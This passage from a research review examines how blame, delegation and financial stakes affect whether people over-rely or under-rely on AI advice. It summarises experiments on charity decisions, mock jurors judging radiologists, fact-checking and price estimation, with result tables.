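| An AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| Another participant | 20.7% | 15.9% |

Making the donation real widened the gap between delegation to the AI and delegation to a person from 5 to 14 percentage points. In this task, people who only imagined the consequences understated their willingness to use AI, so we should be cautious about treating the students' choices in Wolfsburg as a forecast of what hospitals or courts would do. Participants with an imaginary donation also never had to pick a charity, so delegating saved them no effort. That might explain why delegation to the AI was higher when the donation was real, but it cannot explain why delegation to people was lower.

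Hüholt and Szech think AI offers a respectable way to avoid responsibility, because passing a moral choice to a random stranger is hard to justify, while people can more easily believe that an AI knows better, especially when the instructions don't explain how it works. The AI was a neural network trained on other participants' choices, so it had no special moral insight. Hüholt and Szech point out that people who could delegate to the AI rated its abilities higher if the donation was real (2.81 out of 5) than if it wasn't (2.63). People who could delegate to a human rated AI the same either way.

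The reasons that participants gave fit this account less well. Going by the percentages from the first experiment, 68 of 400 people delegated to the AI and 27 of 400 delegated to a person. Almost the same number in each group, 13 and 12, said they wanted to hand over responsibility. But 30 people said the AI would make a better decision, while only one said that about another participant. If those reasons are accurate, most of the extra delegation came from trust in the AI's judgment. Some of that trust may be self-serving, as Hüholt and Szech argue, but a shift of 0.18 points on a five-point scale seems too small to explain most of it.

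By contrast, a meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* found that people strongly preferred human advice when they had to act on it, and were more open to AI when little was at stake. The article's example is choosing a health plan, where people want good advice for themselves, whereas the donation had no correct answer, it affected only other people, and the human alternative was a stranger with no expertise.

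### Does blame pass to the machine?

Delegating to avoid blame works only if other people then blame the delegator less. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested this with 149 participants at a German university. Each solved ten logic puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine a third person's bonus. The substitute was another participant for about half of them and, for the rest, an algorithm designed to make as many mistakes as the participants did. The third person could raise or cut the decider's pay by up to €4, setting a separate amount for each combination of choice and outcome.

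| Average change to the decider's pay | Own answer failed | Substitute failed | Own answer succeeded | Substitute succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute was a person | +€0.73 | +€0.83 | +€2.03 | +€2.09 |
| Substitute was an algorithm | +€0.85 | +€1.30 | +€2.38 | +€2.70 |

People gave a reward on average even after a failure, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward. After a failure, deciders who had relied on the algorithm received a little over 40 cents more than those who had relied on themselves. Relying on another person brought no significant benefit. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people escape punishment. However, deciders who used the algorithm also received about 30 cents more after a success. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is close enough to the difference after a failure to suggest a simpler explanation, that evaluators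 approved of using the algorithm whatever the outcome.

The deciders did not take much advantage of this leniency. In the algorithm group 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of puzzles that deciders thought they had got wrong predicted delegation much better than which group they were in. They seem to have delegated mainly to get the third person a better result.

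In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) used a version of the dictator game in which two players jointly decide how much money a passive recipient gets. People felt no less responsible or guilty when their partner was a machine than when it was a person.

People seem more willing to use a machine to avoid blame when they profit from the wrongdoing. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, in which people behaved more dishonestly when they delegated to AI. Irlenbusch notes that this happened especially when people could set the AI a general goal or supply training examples, which let them get a dishonest result without asking for one. The deciders in Feier and colleagues' experiment had less to hide because they gained nothing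 from the third person's loss.

### Why a human adviser can be easier to blame

The wish to share responsibility can also lead people to avoid AI. In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023), 806 participants imagined sitting on a company board facing an investment decision or on a committee for clinical trials. They rated how responsible a human adviser and an algorithm would be, then chose between them. They considered the human more responsible, which made them more likely to choose the human, even after the researchers accounted for how competent each adviser seemed.

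Some participants also read a disclaimer that made it harder to pass responsibility to the adviser. It affected how much responsibility they assigned to a human adviser but not to an algorithm, perhaps because they had never expected an algorithm to answer for its advice. The decisions were hypothetical, and rating responsibility just before choosing may have made people give it more weight. Still, the result suggests a reason to reject even an accurate AI. It has no stakes and cannot share the consequences of a mistake, whereas a human adviser can apologise, lose a client or face a lawsuit.

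This may also explain some of what Filiz and colleagues found. Their students chose between software and doctors, drivers or legal specialists, who could take some of the blame if a customer came to harm. The students could have preferred a person for that reason, particularly in the grave cases, without doubting the software. The experiment did not measure whether blame affected their choices.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

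Doctors worry about blame from courts as well as from colleagues and patients. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist predicted that if a patient died after a doctor trusted a machine, the fault would still be the doctor's. Others feared legal trouble if they went against the AI. The physicians in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) considered their own judgment the best protection, but worried that they and their colleagues would default to the AI's decision in a busy hospital.

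In experiments, mock jurors judge doctors more harshly mainly when the doctors disagree with the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 laypeople judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In a case about a missed brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when no AI was mentioned, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. These jurors did not assign the extra blame that the under-use claim assumes, since a radiologist who made the same mistake as the AI fared no worse than one who made it when no AI was mentioned.

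Telling jurors about the AI's errors also helped the radiologist. When the AI had missed the bleed too and jurors learned how often its negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people otherwise assume AI is always right.

A later experiment by the same research group used the brain-bleed case to test whether the order of work matters. The AI had correctly flagged the scan, and the radiologist had overruled it. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 mock jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist had first read it without the AI and then again with it, only 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient, close to the figure for cases with no AI. The second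 procedure is the judge-advisor design. Researchers need the first answer to measure reliance, and giving one may also protect a doctor in court.

Grayson Baird, a co-author quoted in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, thinks such judgments discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Patients would then face unnecessary tests and anxiety because their doctors were being cautious. This is over-reliance caused by fear of blame, and it is strongest when the AI reports a positive finding, because a radiologist who follows up a false alarm is unlikely to end up like these defendants, who had all missed something that badly harmed the patient.

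*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) used a case in which following the AI could also lead to harm, whereas jurors in the brain-bleed cases knew that the AI had been right. A woman with ovarian cancer deteriorated because of her chemotherapy dose. In different versions, the AI had recommended a standard or a nonstandard dose, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. A total of 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians scored from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. (German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.)

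Tacconelli and colleagues report that raters in all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept advice to give the standard dose than to reject it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting were about equally reasonable. But a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose also departs from standard care, so the first comparison combines two possible faults. We can separate them by grouping the average scores according to the dose that the patient received:

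| Raters | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

For the same dose and harm, participants gave doctors higher scores in all six comparisons when the AI had agreed with the doctor. Among US adults, the AI's agreement raised scores by about 0.4 points for either dose. Among German physicians, it raised scores for the nonstandard dose by 0.76 points, enough to make that dose look as reasonable as the standard one. Two of the six differences, those in German physicians' scores for the standard dose and German adults' scores for the nonstandard dose, are small enough to be due to chance.

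These are individual opinions about short written cases, whereas a real jury would hear experts and deliberate. The cases also cover only patients who came to harm, but a doctor deciding whether to follow an AI must consider how likely harm is. Doctors who fear being sued for following an AI may not know that jurors tend to see this differently, so fear of blame could still cause under-reliance even if the blame would fall on doctors who disagree with the AI.

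### What determines the direction

Fear of blame pushes people towards whichever choice they expect to be easier to defend. This depends mainly on what the alternative to the AI is. A professional adviser can share responsibility for a bad investment, so people who want to share it have reason to prefer an adviser to an AI. People who want to avoid a moral choice have a better excuse if they leave it to an AI than to a random stranger. A radiologist who rejects an AI's flag on a scan overrules a warning that a lawyer can later show to a jury.

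What people know about the AI's accuracy also matters. Hüholt and Szech told participants nothing about it, so they could believe that the AI was a good moral judge. The mock jurors became more forgiving of a radiologist when they learned that the AI made mistakes. Control matters too. Irlenbusch suggests that experts may resist AI for good reason if they must answer for a system they do not fully control, as research on experienced workers indicates.

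Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, varied how responsibility was assigned while keeping the task the same. They had 96 licensed physicians diagnose ten written cases, see advice from ChatGPT, and revise their answers if they wished. One group read that they bore full responsibility, and another that the physician and the AI's developers shared it equally. A third group had "dynamic" responsibility and was reminded of their accountability when they and the AI disagreed. A control group received no such instructions.

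Physicians with equal or dynamic responsibility agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than those in the control group or with full responsibility. Final accuracy was 59% in the control group, 60% with full responsibility, 50% with equal responsibility and 72% with dynamic responsibility. Full responsibility did not significantly change accuracy, perhaps because doctors already assume they are responsible. The drop with equal responsibility could be due to chance, but the gap between equal and dynamic responsibility is too large to be explained that way.

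Sharing the blame therefore seems to have increased the use of AI, as one would expect if blame had been discouraging doctors from using it, but it did not improve their diagnoses. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who shared responsibility equally may have left some of the thinking to the AI, though they did not measure this. The reminders may have worked by prompting physicians to look again at the disputed cases. If so, a prompt that did not mention responsibility might work as well. Each group had only 24 physicians, and none faced real liability for a wrong diagnosis.

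## Experiments that raise the money a person can win or lose

Filiz and colleagues varied the gravity of the task and kept the prize at €4. Other researchers have kept the task the same and changed what participants can win or lose. In most of these experiments, nobody judges the participants afterwards, so blame is not a factor and the acceptance rule from *When Thinking Pays Off* should apply directly. If it does, people should over-rely on AI less as the money grows, and they should start to under-rely on it only if they misjudge its accuracy or their own.

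With more money at stake, people resisted wrong advice better in two experiments but seemed to resist it worse in two others.

### Stakes that made people resist wrong advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online studies with 3,132 participants. All participants received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose questions that it nearly always got wrong. After the first study, they replaced the model's live responses with one of three answers it had given earlier.

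In the first two studies, which involved no stakes, participants without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. Those who could consult it declined to answer 6% and 3%.

In the other three studies, half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. For the other half, answers had no effect on pay. Among participants with access to the AI in Study 2, those with no money at stake asked for its advice on an average of 5.44 of the six questions, compared with 4.93 for those with money at stake. In Study 3, which reminded participants of the payment rule at every question, the averages were 5.27 and 4.53. Accuracy among participants with access to the AI was higher when money was at stake, at 17% compared with 10% in Study 2 and 16% compared with 11% in Study 3.

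Study 4 helps to separate following advice from asking for it, because the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question. Stakes doubled the accuracy of people with the AI, from 7% to 14%, so they must have rejected more of its advice. The researchers did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. But stakes did not improve accuracy among people without the AI in Study 3 or Study 4, where it stayed at 27% or 28%, so it seems unlikely that 10 cents led many people to use a search engine.

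Even with money at stake, people relied on the AI far too much. In Study 3, participants who had both the AI and money at stake answered 16% of the questions correctly, declined to answer 8%, and got the other 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, they would have lost 36 cents over six questions, nearly as much as their base pay of £0.30. Participants without the AI would have lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

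The payment rule made it worth answering only if a person was more than 50% sure. In Study 2, participants with the AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, so answering made sense given what most of them believed, although they were right on only 17% of the questions. Higher stakes give people a reason to act more carefully on their beliefs about an AI, but the beliefs can still be wrong. The participants' beliefs were also reasonable. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the vehicle but were often right on the rest.

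In the third experiment of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 450 people solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people into an obvious but wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer half of the puzzles correctly and the other half incorrectly. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right, which gave them a way to discover the chatbot's mistakes. The control group got neither the money nor the feedback.

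Participants who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers 20.0% of the time in the control group and 42.3% of the time in the group with money and feedback. They followed its correct answers 87.6% and 92.2% of the time, respectively. The group with money and feedback was therefore better at telling good advice from bad. These figures cover only the puzzles on which people chose to open the chat, so part of the difference could come from a change in when they opened it. But across all puzzles where the chatbot's answer was wrong, including those where people didn't open the chat, accuracy was also higher with money and feedback (45.5%) than in the control group (30.7%).

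It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the money, because participants also received feedback. Someone who has just learned that the chatbot misled her has a good reason to doubt its next answer, whatever she is earning. Bad advice still did harm despite the money and feedback. Participants in this group were right 64.2% of the time on the one puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot, but only 45.5% of the time when they could use a chatbot that was wrong.

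### Stakes that made people follow wrong advice

Johnson found that higher stakes increased over-reliance, after predicting that they would reduce it. Fifty-two people diagnosed computer-generated creatures called Blockies, which were ill if they showed at least two of a set of symptoms. Participants first judged 40 images alone, then judged the same images in a different order with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and expected a bonus of £1.50, while the raised-stakes group read that it was life-threatening and expected £4.50. Both groups could lose the bonus by making too many mistakes, though Johnson paid everyone £4.50 in the end.

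The raised-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis when they had the AI's advice, but they also made more mistakes on the images that the AI got wrong. That count includes mistakes they would have made anyway, so RAIR and RSR are more informative. The typical low-stakes participant ended up with the AI's answer in 61% of disagreements where the AI was right (median RAIR 0.61) and 58% of those where it was wrong (median RSR 0.42). For the typical raised-stakes participant, both figures were 67% (median RAIR 0.67, median RSR 0.33).

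Neither group showed much ability to tell good advice from bad, and the raised-stakes group appears simply to have followed more advice. The differences in the two ratios could be due to chance, though the difference in RSR only narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Because participants could barely tell good advice from bad, anyone who could correctly diagnose fewer than 28 of the 40 images alone would have done better to follow this AI more often. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

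Johnson also found that at low stakes, the odds that a participant kept a correct answer against wrong advice roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time (an odds ratio of 3.09). At raised stakes, extra time made almost no difference, since raising the stakes multiplied this odds ratio by 0.32, which brings it to about 1. Johnson concludes that at raised stakes, longer deliberation was increasingly associated with following the AI even when it was wrong, but that is a stronger claim than these estimates support.

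The bonus, the story and the accuracy target all changed together, so it is also hard to tell which of them the raised-stakes group was responding to. At low stakes, participants needed 75% accuracy for the full bonus, which shrank to nothing at 60%. At raised stakes, those thresholds were 90% and 75%. Someone who followed the AI every time would have scored 70%, enough for two-thirds of the small bonus and none of the large one. The raised-stakes group had more reason to try to outdo the AI, yet they followed it at least as much. The median participant in both groups gave the importance of the diagnosis the highest possible rating, so the raised-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake.

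In the first version of *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (October 2024), Haduong and Smith analysed 85 participants and found that people used AI advice better when the stakes were high. In the 2025 version, they analysed 302 participants, each of whom worked under three kinds of pressure, and found instead that a threatened loss mostly made people's use of advice worse.

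The 2025 version used almost the same task as Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews, again with a text classifier that was right on half the reviews. Each participant judged eight reviews for a bonus of 50 cents per correct answer, eight with the same bonus but a loss of 80 cents per wrong answer, and eight with the bonus paid only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. One group saw no explanation of the classifier's verdicts, another saw the words that had influenced them, and a third read a justification by ChatGPT, which could write one for either verdict.

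Under the threat of losing money, RSR fell by 6% in the group without explanations and by 8% in the group with ChatGPT's explanations, where RAIR also fell by 5%. But these changes may be noise, because the kind of pressure did not significantly predict either ratio in a regression. Each participant saw only four wrong verdicts under each kind of pressure. Since people working alone judge about 55% of such reviews correctly, a typical participant was initially right on only about two of the four.

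The later study deserves more weight because it is larger, but it only casts doubt on the 2024 result and is not good evidence for the opposite. The time limit had a clearer effect. People answered in about 20 seconds instead of 30, and their accuracy fell. The threat of a loss did not change their speed, so there is no sign that it made them work harder.

### Why the results differ

The table sets the experiments side by side. The figures for accuracy describe people with access to AI.

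| Experiment | People | Task | AI accuracy | Stakes | Use of AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2 | 812 | Film details | Almost always wrong | None, or ±$0.10 per answer | Requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 of six | Rose from 10% to 17% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3 | 843 | Film details | Almost always wrong | As above, with reminders | Requests fell from 5.27 to 4.53 of six | Rose from 11% to 16% |
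| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4 | 853 | Film details | Almost always wrong | As in Study 3 | Advice appeared automatically | Rose from 7% to 14% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | 450 | Reasoning puzzles | 50% | None, or $0.20 and a lottery entry per correct answer, with feedback | People rejected more wrong advice and followed slightly more right advice | Rose from 50% to 63% |
| Johnson | 52 | Diagnosing invented creatures | 70% | £1.50 and a mild disease, or £4.50 and a deadly one | Over-reliance rose | No significant change |
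| Haduong and Smith, 2025 version | 302 | Spotting fake reviews | 50% | +$0.50 per correct answer, with or without −$0.80 per wrong one | RSR fell in two of three groups, perhaps by chance | Lower with the threat of a loss |

Much of the disagreement comes from the AI's accuracy. When an AI is almost always wrong, any fall in reliance looks like better judgment. In Study 3 of Marcoccia and colleagues, stakes led people to skip the AI on a further 12% of the questions. If the AI had always been right, the same change would have lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points, because people without the AI got only 28% right. The researchers would then have reported that stakes cause under-reliance. Their AI gave almost no good advice to reject, so the studies cannot show whether stakes have this effect. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested how people respond when the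 advice is usually correct.

The tasks also differ in how much effort helps. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, money and feedback raised people's accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% when they worked without the chatbot. The puzzles were solvable, so participants who thought harder had a better answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's. Someone who cannot remember a film or spot a fake review gains little by thinking longer. Johnson suggests that the Blockies were complex enough to leave people unsure of their own diagnoses, and that under pressure they may have deferred to the AI to share responsibility for the decision. The experiment did not test that explanation, but it would explain why extra time did not help.

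Only Shaw and Nave told participants after every answer whether they had been right. Haduong and Smith gave feedback on two practice reviews, then withheld it to keep trust in the classifier constant. Johnson's participants could see the correct diagnoses during practice, and the AI's first six recommendations in the real task were all correct, so a participant who wanted to protect her bonus could reasonably have concluded that the AI was reliable.

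The experiments also differed in whether people could avoid a loss. Marcoccia and colleagues let participants decline to answer, while Haduong and Smith made them call every review genuine or fake. To avoid losing money, Haduong and Smith's participants had to be right about 62% of the time, which is more than most people manage alone. Participants who expect to lose whatever they do may just become anxious. Haduong and Smith tried to measure how participants felt about risk, but a personality questionnaire classed 65% of them as risk-loving while a set of gambles classed 70% as risk-averse.

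Fear of losses does not necessarily make people rely more on AI. In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024) tested whether loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains, would reduce algorithm aversion, and found that it increased it. The experiments in the table cannot separate the effect of fearing a loss from the effect of larger stakes. For example, adding an 80-cent penalty to a 50-cent bonus also increases the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30.

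All of these sums are small. Participants could win or lose at most 60 cents over six film questions, and ten cents a question may not be worth a minute of hard thought. Haduong and Smith guaranteed everyone $20 an hour however they answered. Most of the experiments also compare a small stake with none at all, so we can learn little from them about how a routine decision differs from one that could end a career. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether larger sums, or a threat to people's reputations, would have reduced reliance further.

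The experiments provide almost no evidence that people use AI too little when much is at stake. The only sign is the 5% fall in RAIR among people who read ChatGPT's explanations, which could easily be chance. Shaw and Nave's participants followed slightly more of the good advice when they had money at stake and received feedback. This fits the model, but it does not rule out under-use in hospitals or courts, where people, unlike the participants, have to answer for their mistakes.

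### A test that could find under-reliance

Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, have registered an experiment better suited to finding under-reliance. The three Clemson University economists planned to recruit 400 people to count objects in images, paying 25 cents for each correct count and deducting 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for each wrong one, depending on the group. The AI is right two-thirds of the time, so a person who always followed it would earn an average of 12.5 cents per task at the lowest penalty and still earn 4.2 cents at the highest.

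Each participant completes 30 tasks with the AI available and 30 without it, then states how much they would pay to have it for another 30. This gives the researchers a benchmark for how stakes should affect people's use of AI. If the AI raises someone's accuracy by five percentage points, having it for 30 tasks is worth about 56 cents at the lowest penalty and 94 cents at the highest, because avoiding a mistake saves more money when the penalty is higher. Chupak and colleagues predict that willingness to pay will rise with the penalty. If it fell among people who thought the AI made them more accurate, that would be good evidence for the under-use claim.

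Participants also estimate how accurate the AI is and how many tasks they got right. The researchers record separately whether participants look at the AI's count and whether they enter it as their own, which would show whether higher penalties make people avoid advice or just check it more carefully. The researchers planned to finish collecting data on 7 October 2026, and the registration contains no results.

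### Under-reliance without high stakes

People can also under-use AI when the stakes are modest and the same for everyone. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants earned 35 cents for each statement they correctly classified as true or false, plus a chance of winning $20 that grew with their accuracy. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. For every statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true.

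The researchers had calibrated these estimates, meaning that about 80% of the statements given an 80% chance of being true were true. They explained this to participants, checked that they understood it, and told them after each answer whether the statement was true. Unlike the people who judged hotel reviews, these participants therefore had the credible evidence about the AI that Irlenbusch's definition of under-reliance requires.

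Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, about the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3%). When the AI gave a 50% chance, they were right 62% of the time, because they could draw on their own knowledge or search online. When it was confident, and so most useful, they relied on it too little and would have done better to follow it. In one version of the second stage, participants saw only three estimates: 24%, 57% or 81%. They were right 73% of the time at the lowest estimate and 78% at the highest, while following the AI would have been right 76% and 81% of the time.

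Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. Overconfidence is hard to tell apart from distrust of the AI, because both make people ignore good advice. To separate the two, the researchers estimated how much weight participants gave to their own information and to the AI's estimate, and compared each with the weight implied by probability theory. Participants gave roughly the right weight to the AI's estimate and too much to their own information.

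This result depends on the assumption that everyone combines the two sources in the same way. An earlier study of medical diagnosis by Agarwal and others found the opposite, that people gave too little weight to the AI. In the fact-checking experiment, the careful explanation of the AI's accuracy may have reduced people's distrust of it.

Differences in what participants knew may explain why these findings differ from those of Marcoccia and colleagues, whose participants trusted the AI far too much. Most of those participants knew little about the films, and without the AI they got only about 28% of the questions right. Fact-checkers without the AI were right 69% of the time and could usually find some evidence of their own. People can be overconfident in their own information only if they think they have some, so the same person might over-rely on an AI for questions she knows nothing about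 and under-rely on it in her own profession.

Under the acceptance rule, overconfidence can also be mistaken for an effect of stakes, and it does more harm as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that even the best division of fact-checking between people and GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone.

People may also reject help because they want to decide for themselves. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with real payments, one about hiring and one about forecasting. Participants could delegate decisions to an AI and, in a separate choice, to another person. They delegated too little to both, even when they knew both performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person. Hüholt and Szech's participants showed the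 same preference when they chose between charities.

If participants had not also been offered a human delegate, this reluctance would have looked like algorithm aversion. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that it reflects a wish for control, so efforts to build trust in AI may do little to change it. Overconfidence could also explain it, since people who overrate their own judgment have a reason to reject any delegate. Telling them that the delegates perform better should weaken that reason, but some may believe they are an exception.

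Researchers can estimate how much people value control by paying them to give it up. *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, proposes a menu of choices that varies how much a person gains or loses by letting an algorithm decide. In three experiments with 841 participants, Gabi Schaap and colleagues found that people trade off control against other benefits. The experiments compared human and algorithmic agents in financial and romantic situations, and participants showed little automatic dislike of the algorithms. How much they cared about control depended on the situation.

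Higher stakes could make the wish for control a weaker or a stronger cause of under-reliance. Take again the person who is right 76% of the time, with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and suppose that making the decision herself is worth 0.3 to her. Subtracting 0.1 for the effort leaves 0.2. The AI's extra accuracy is worth only 0.08, so she decides herself. At ten times the stakes, the extra accuracy is worth 0.8, and she lets the AI decide. This assumes that the value she places on control stays the same. If she cares more about control when a decision matters more, as a parent choosing a child's treatment might, higher stakes could make her less willing to use the AI even though she knows it is better.

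## Experiments that change the rule by which a person is paid

An employer can spend the same budget on a fixed wage, a payment for each correct answer or a prize for the best worker. Each rule rewards a different way of using AI. Researchers began testing this decades before language models existed, using simple formulas instead of AI.

### When pay led people away from a good formula

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, asked people to predict from grades which of 20 students had won honors. According to Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, participants received a formula and were told that it was right 70% of the time and hard to beat. Those who were not paid for correct predictions were right 66% of the time. Those who earned 10 cents for each correct prediction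 used the formula less and were right 63% of the time. (A table in the same review gives slightly different percentages, also with the unpaid group ahead.) The gap is less than one student in 20, but both groups could have reached 70% by always using the formula.

Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, found something similar when people predicted companies' bond ratings from three financial measures. Some also had a decision aid, a score that helped predict the rating. In some groups, the best two of 51 participants each won a prize worth about $121 in 1997 money. The table gives the average number of correct ratings.

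| | No prize | Prize for the best two |
|---|---|---|
| Without the decision aid | 4.64 | 5.58 |
| With the decision aid | 6.38 | 6.04 |

The prize helped people who had only the financial figures and hurt people who also had the aid. The aid added 1.74 correct ratings without a prize but only 0.46 with one.

Camerer and Hogarth attribute the finding to unproductive effort. Money makes people try harder, and the obvious way to do that is to add their own judgment to the formula or replace it. In the honors experiment this could only make predictions worse, because Arkes and colleagues had simulated the data so that nothing outside the formula helped predict the result. But nobody measured the participants' effort directly, and under the acceptance rule overconfidence would have the same effect.

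Ashton's prize may also have encouraged gambling. If 50 rivals all copy the aid, a person who copies it too will tie with them and have about a 4% chance of winning one of the two prizes. If she instead overrides it for one company, where the aid has a 50% chance of being right and her own guess has a 25% chance, her expected score falls. But her chance of a prize rises to about 26%, because she beats everyone if her guess is right. Consistent with this, the variance of scores among people with the aid rose from 1.85 to 3.35 when there was a prize, while among people without it the variance fell from 3.57 to 1.74. But gambling for a prize cannot explain why people did worse when they earned 10 cents for each correct answer.

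### Later experiments found more reliance

Camerer and Hogarth expected these results to be controversial and encouraged others to replicate them. Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022), in *Education Increases Decision-rule Use*, tested the idea on real data. Their 171 participants, mostly Dutch, predicted the first-year grades of 40 applicants to a psychology degree from school grades, an admission test and a personal statement. They also saw a formula's prediction, based on the school grades and the test. Some could earn up to €5 for accuracy, and some watched a ten-minute video explaining why formulas are usually more accurate than human judgment.

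The researchers expected pay to drive people away from the formula unless they had seen the video. Instead, paid participants stayed slightly closer to it. The difference was only just statistically significant, and there was no clear sign that the video changed it. It also seems to have improved accuracy little. Among people who had not seen the video, the correlation between predictions and the applicants' actual grades was 0.19 lower than the formula's, with or without pay.

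In the largest test, reported in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026), 1,489 people estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. They first estimated each price from the listing. About two-thirds then saw an estimate from a machine-learning model trained on local listings, and everyone gave a final answer. Roughly a third of participants received fixed pay, a third were paid according to their own performance, and a third competed in a tournament. About half of those who saw advice read that the advice also drew on five people who knew the Viennese property market.

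The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved from her first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first says €60, sees advice of €100 and settles on €80 gives the advice a weight of 50%. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of pay added to this weight, compared with fixed pay.

| Apartment | Performance pay, AI only | Performance pay, AI and experts | Tournament, AI only | Tournament, AI and experts |
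|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +14.3 | +3.2 | +4.5 | −0.4 |
| Second to fifth | +9.3 | +4.8 | +5.7 | +3.1 |
| Sixth to tenth | +9.0 | +4.8 | +7.0 | +1.9 |

When participants thought that the advice came from an AI alone, performance pay and tournament pay both made them rely on it more, although the tournament's effect on the first apartment could be due to chance. Among people with fixed pay, mentioning the experts raised reliance by 9 points on the first apartment and by 4 or 5 points after that. It added less when people already had a financial reason to be accurate, but this difference is clear only for performance pay on the first apartment. Across all ten apartments, the difference for performance pay almost disappears if the weight on advice is allowed to go below 0 or above 100%.

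Relying more on the advice was the right response. When Greiner and colleagues used both numbers to predict the true prices, the best-fitting formula multiplied the advice by about 0.85 and the participant's own first estimate by only about 0.05. People would have done best to adopt the advice almost entirely. Even so, the extra reliance did not significantly reduce their errors, partly because the first estimates and the weights varied so much from person to person. (An earlier abstract of the study, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, had reported that incentives improved performance with and without advice.)

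Here too, the extra effort did little to improve accuracy. Participants with performance pay or a tournament spent about six or seven seconds longer on each apartment, mostly before they saw the advice, but in three of the four groups that had both advice and incentives, their first estimates were no more accurate. Contrary to the older explanation, the effort did not make people cling to their estimates. Even among participants whom the researchers classed as overconfident, performance pay increased reliance on the advice by about 8 points.

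The order of work may be part of the reason. Everyone in Vienna had to make an estimate before seeing the advice, so accepting it saved almost no effort. For people on fixed pay, leaving the first estimate alone was easiest, while performance pay gave people a reason to revise it. They could also compromise between their own price and the advised one, which isn't possible when predicting whether a student will win honors. The tournament did not reverse the effect, so any temptation to gamble must have been weaker than the wish to be accurate.

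The older finding may still hold for some tasks, and Neumann and colleagues cite a third study, from 2011, that supports it. But the Vienna evidence comes from a far larger sample than Ashton's and goes against any general claim that people who earn more for being right will neglect a good algorithm.

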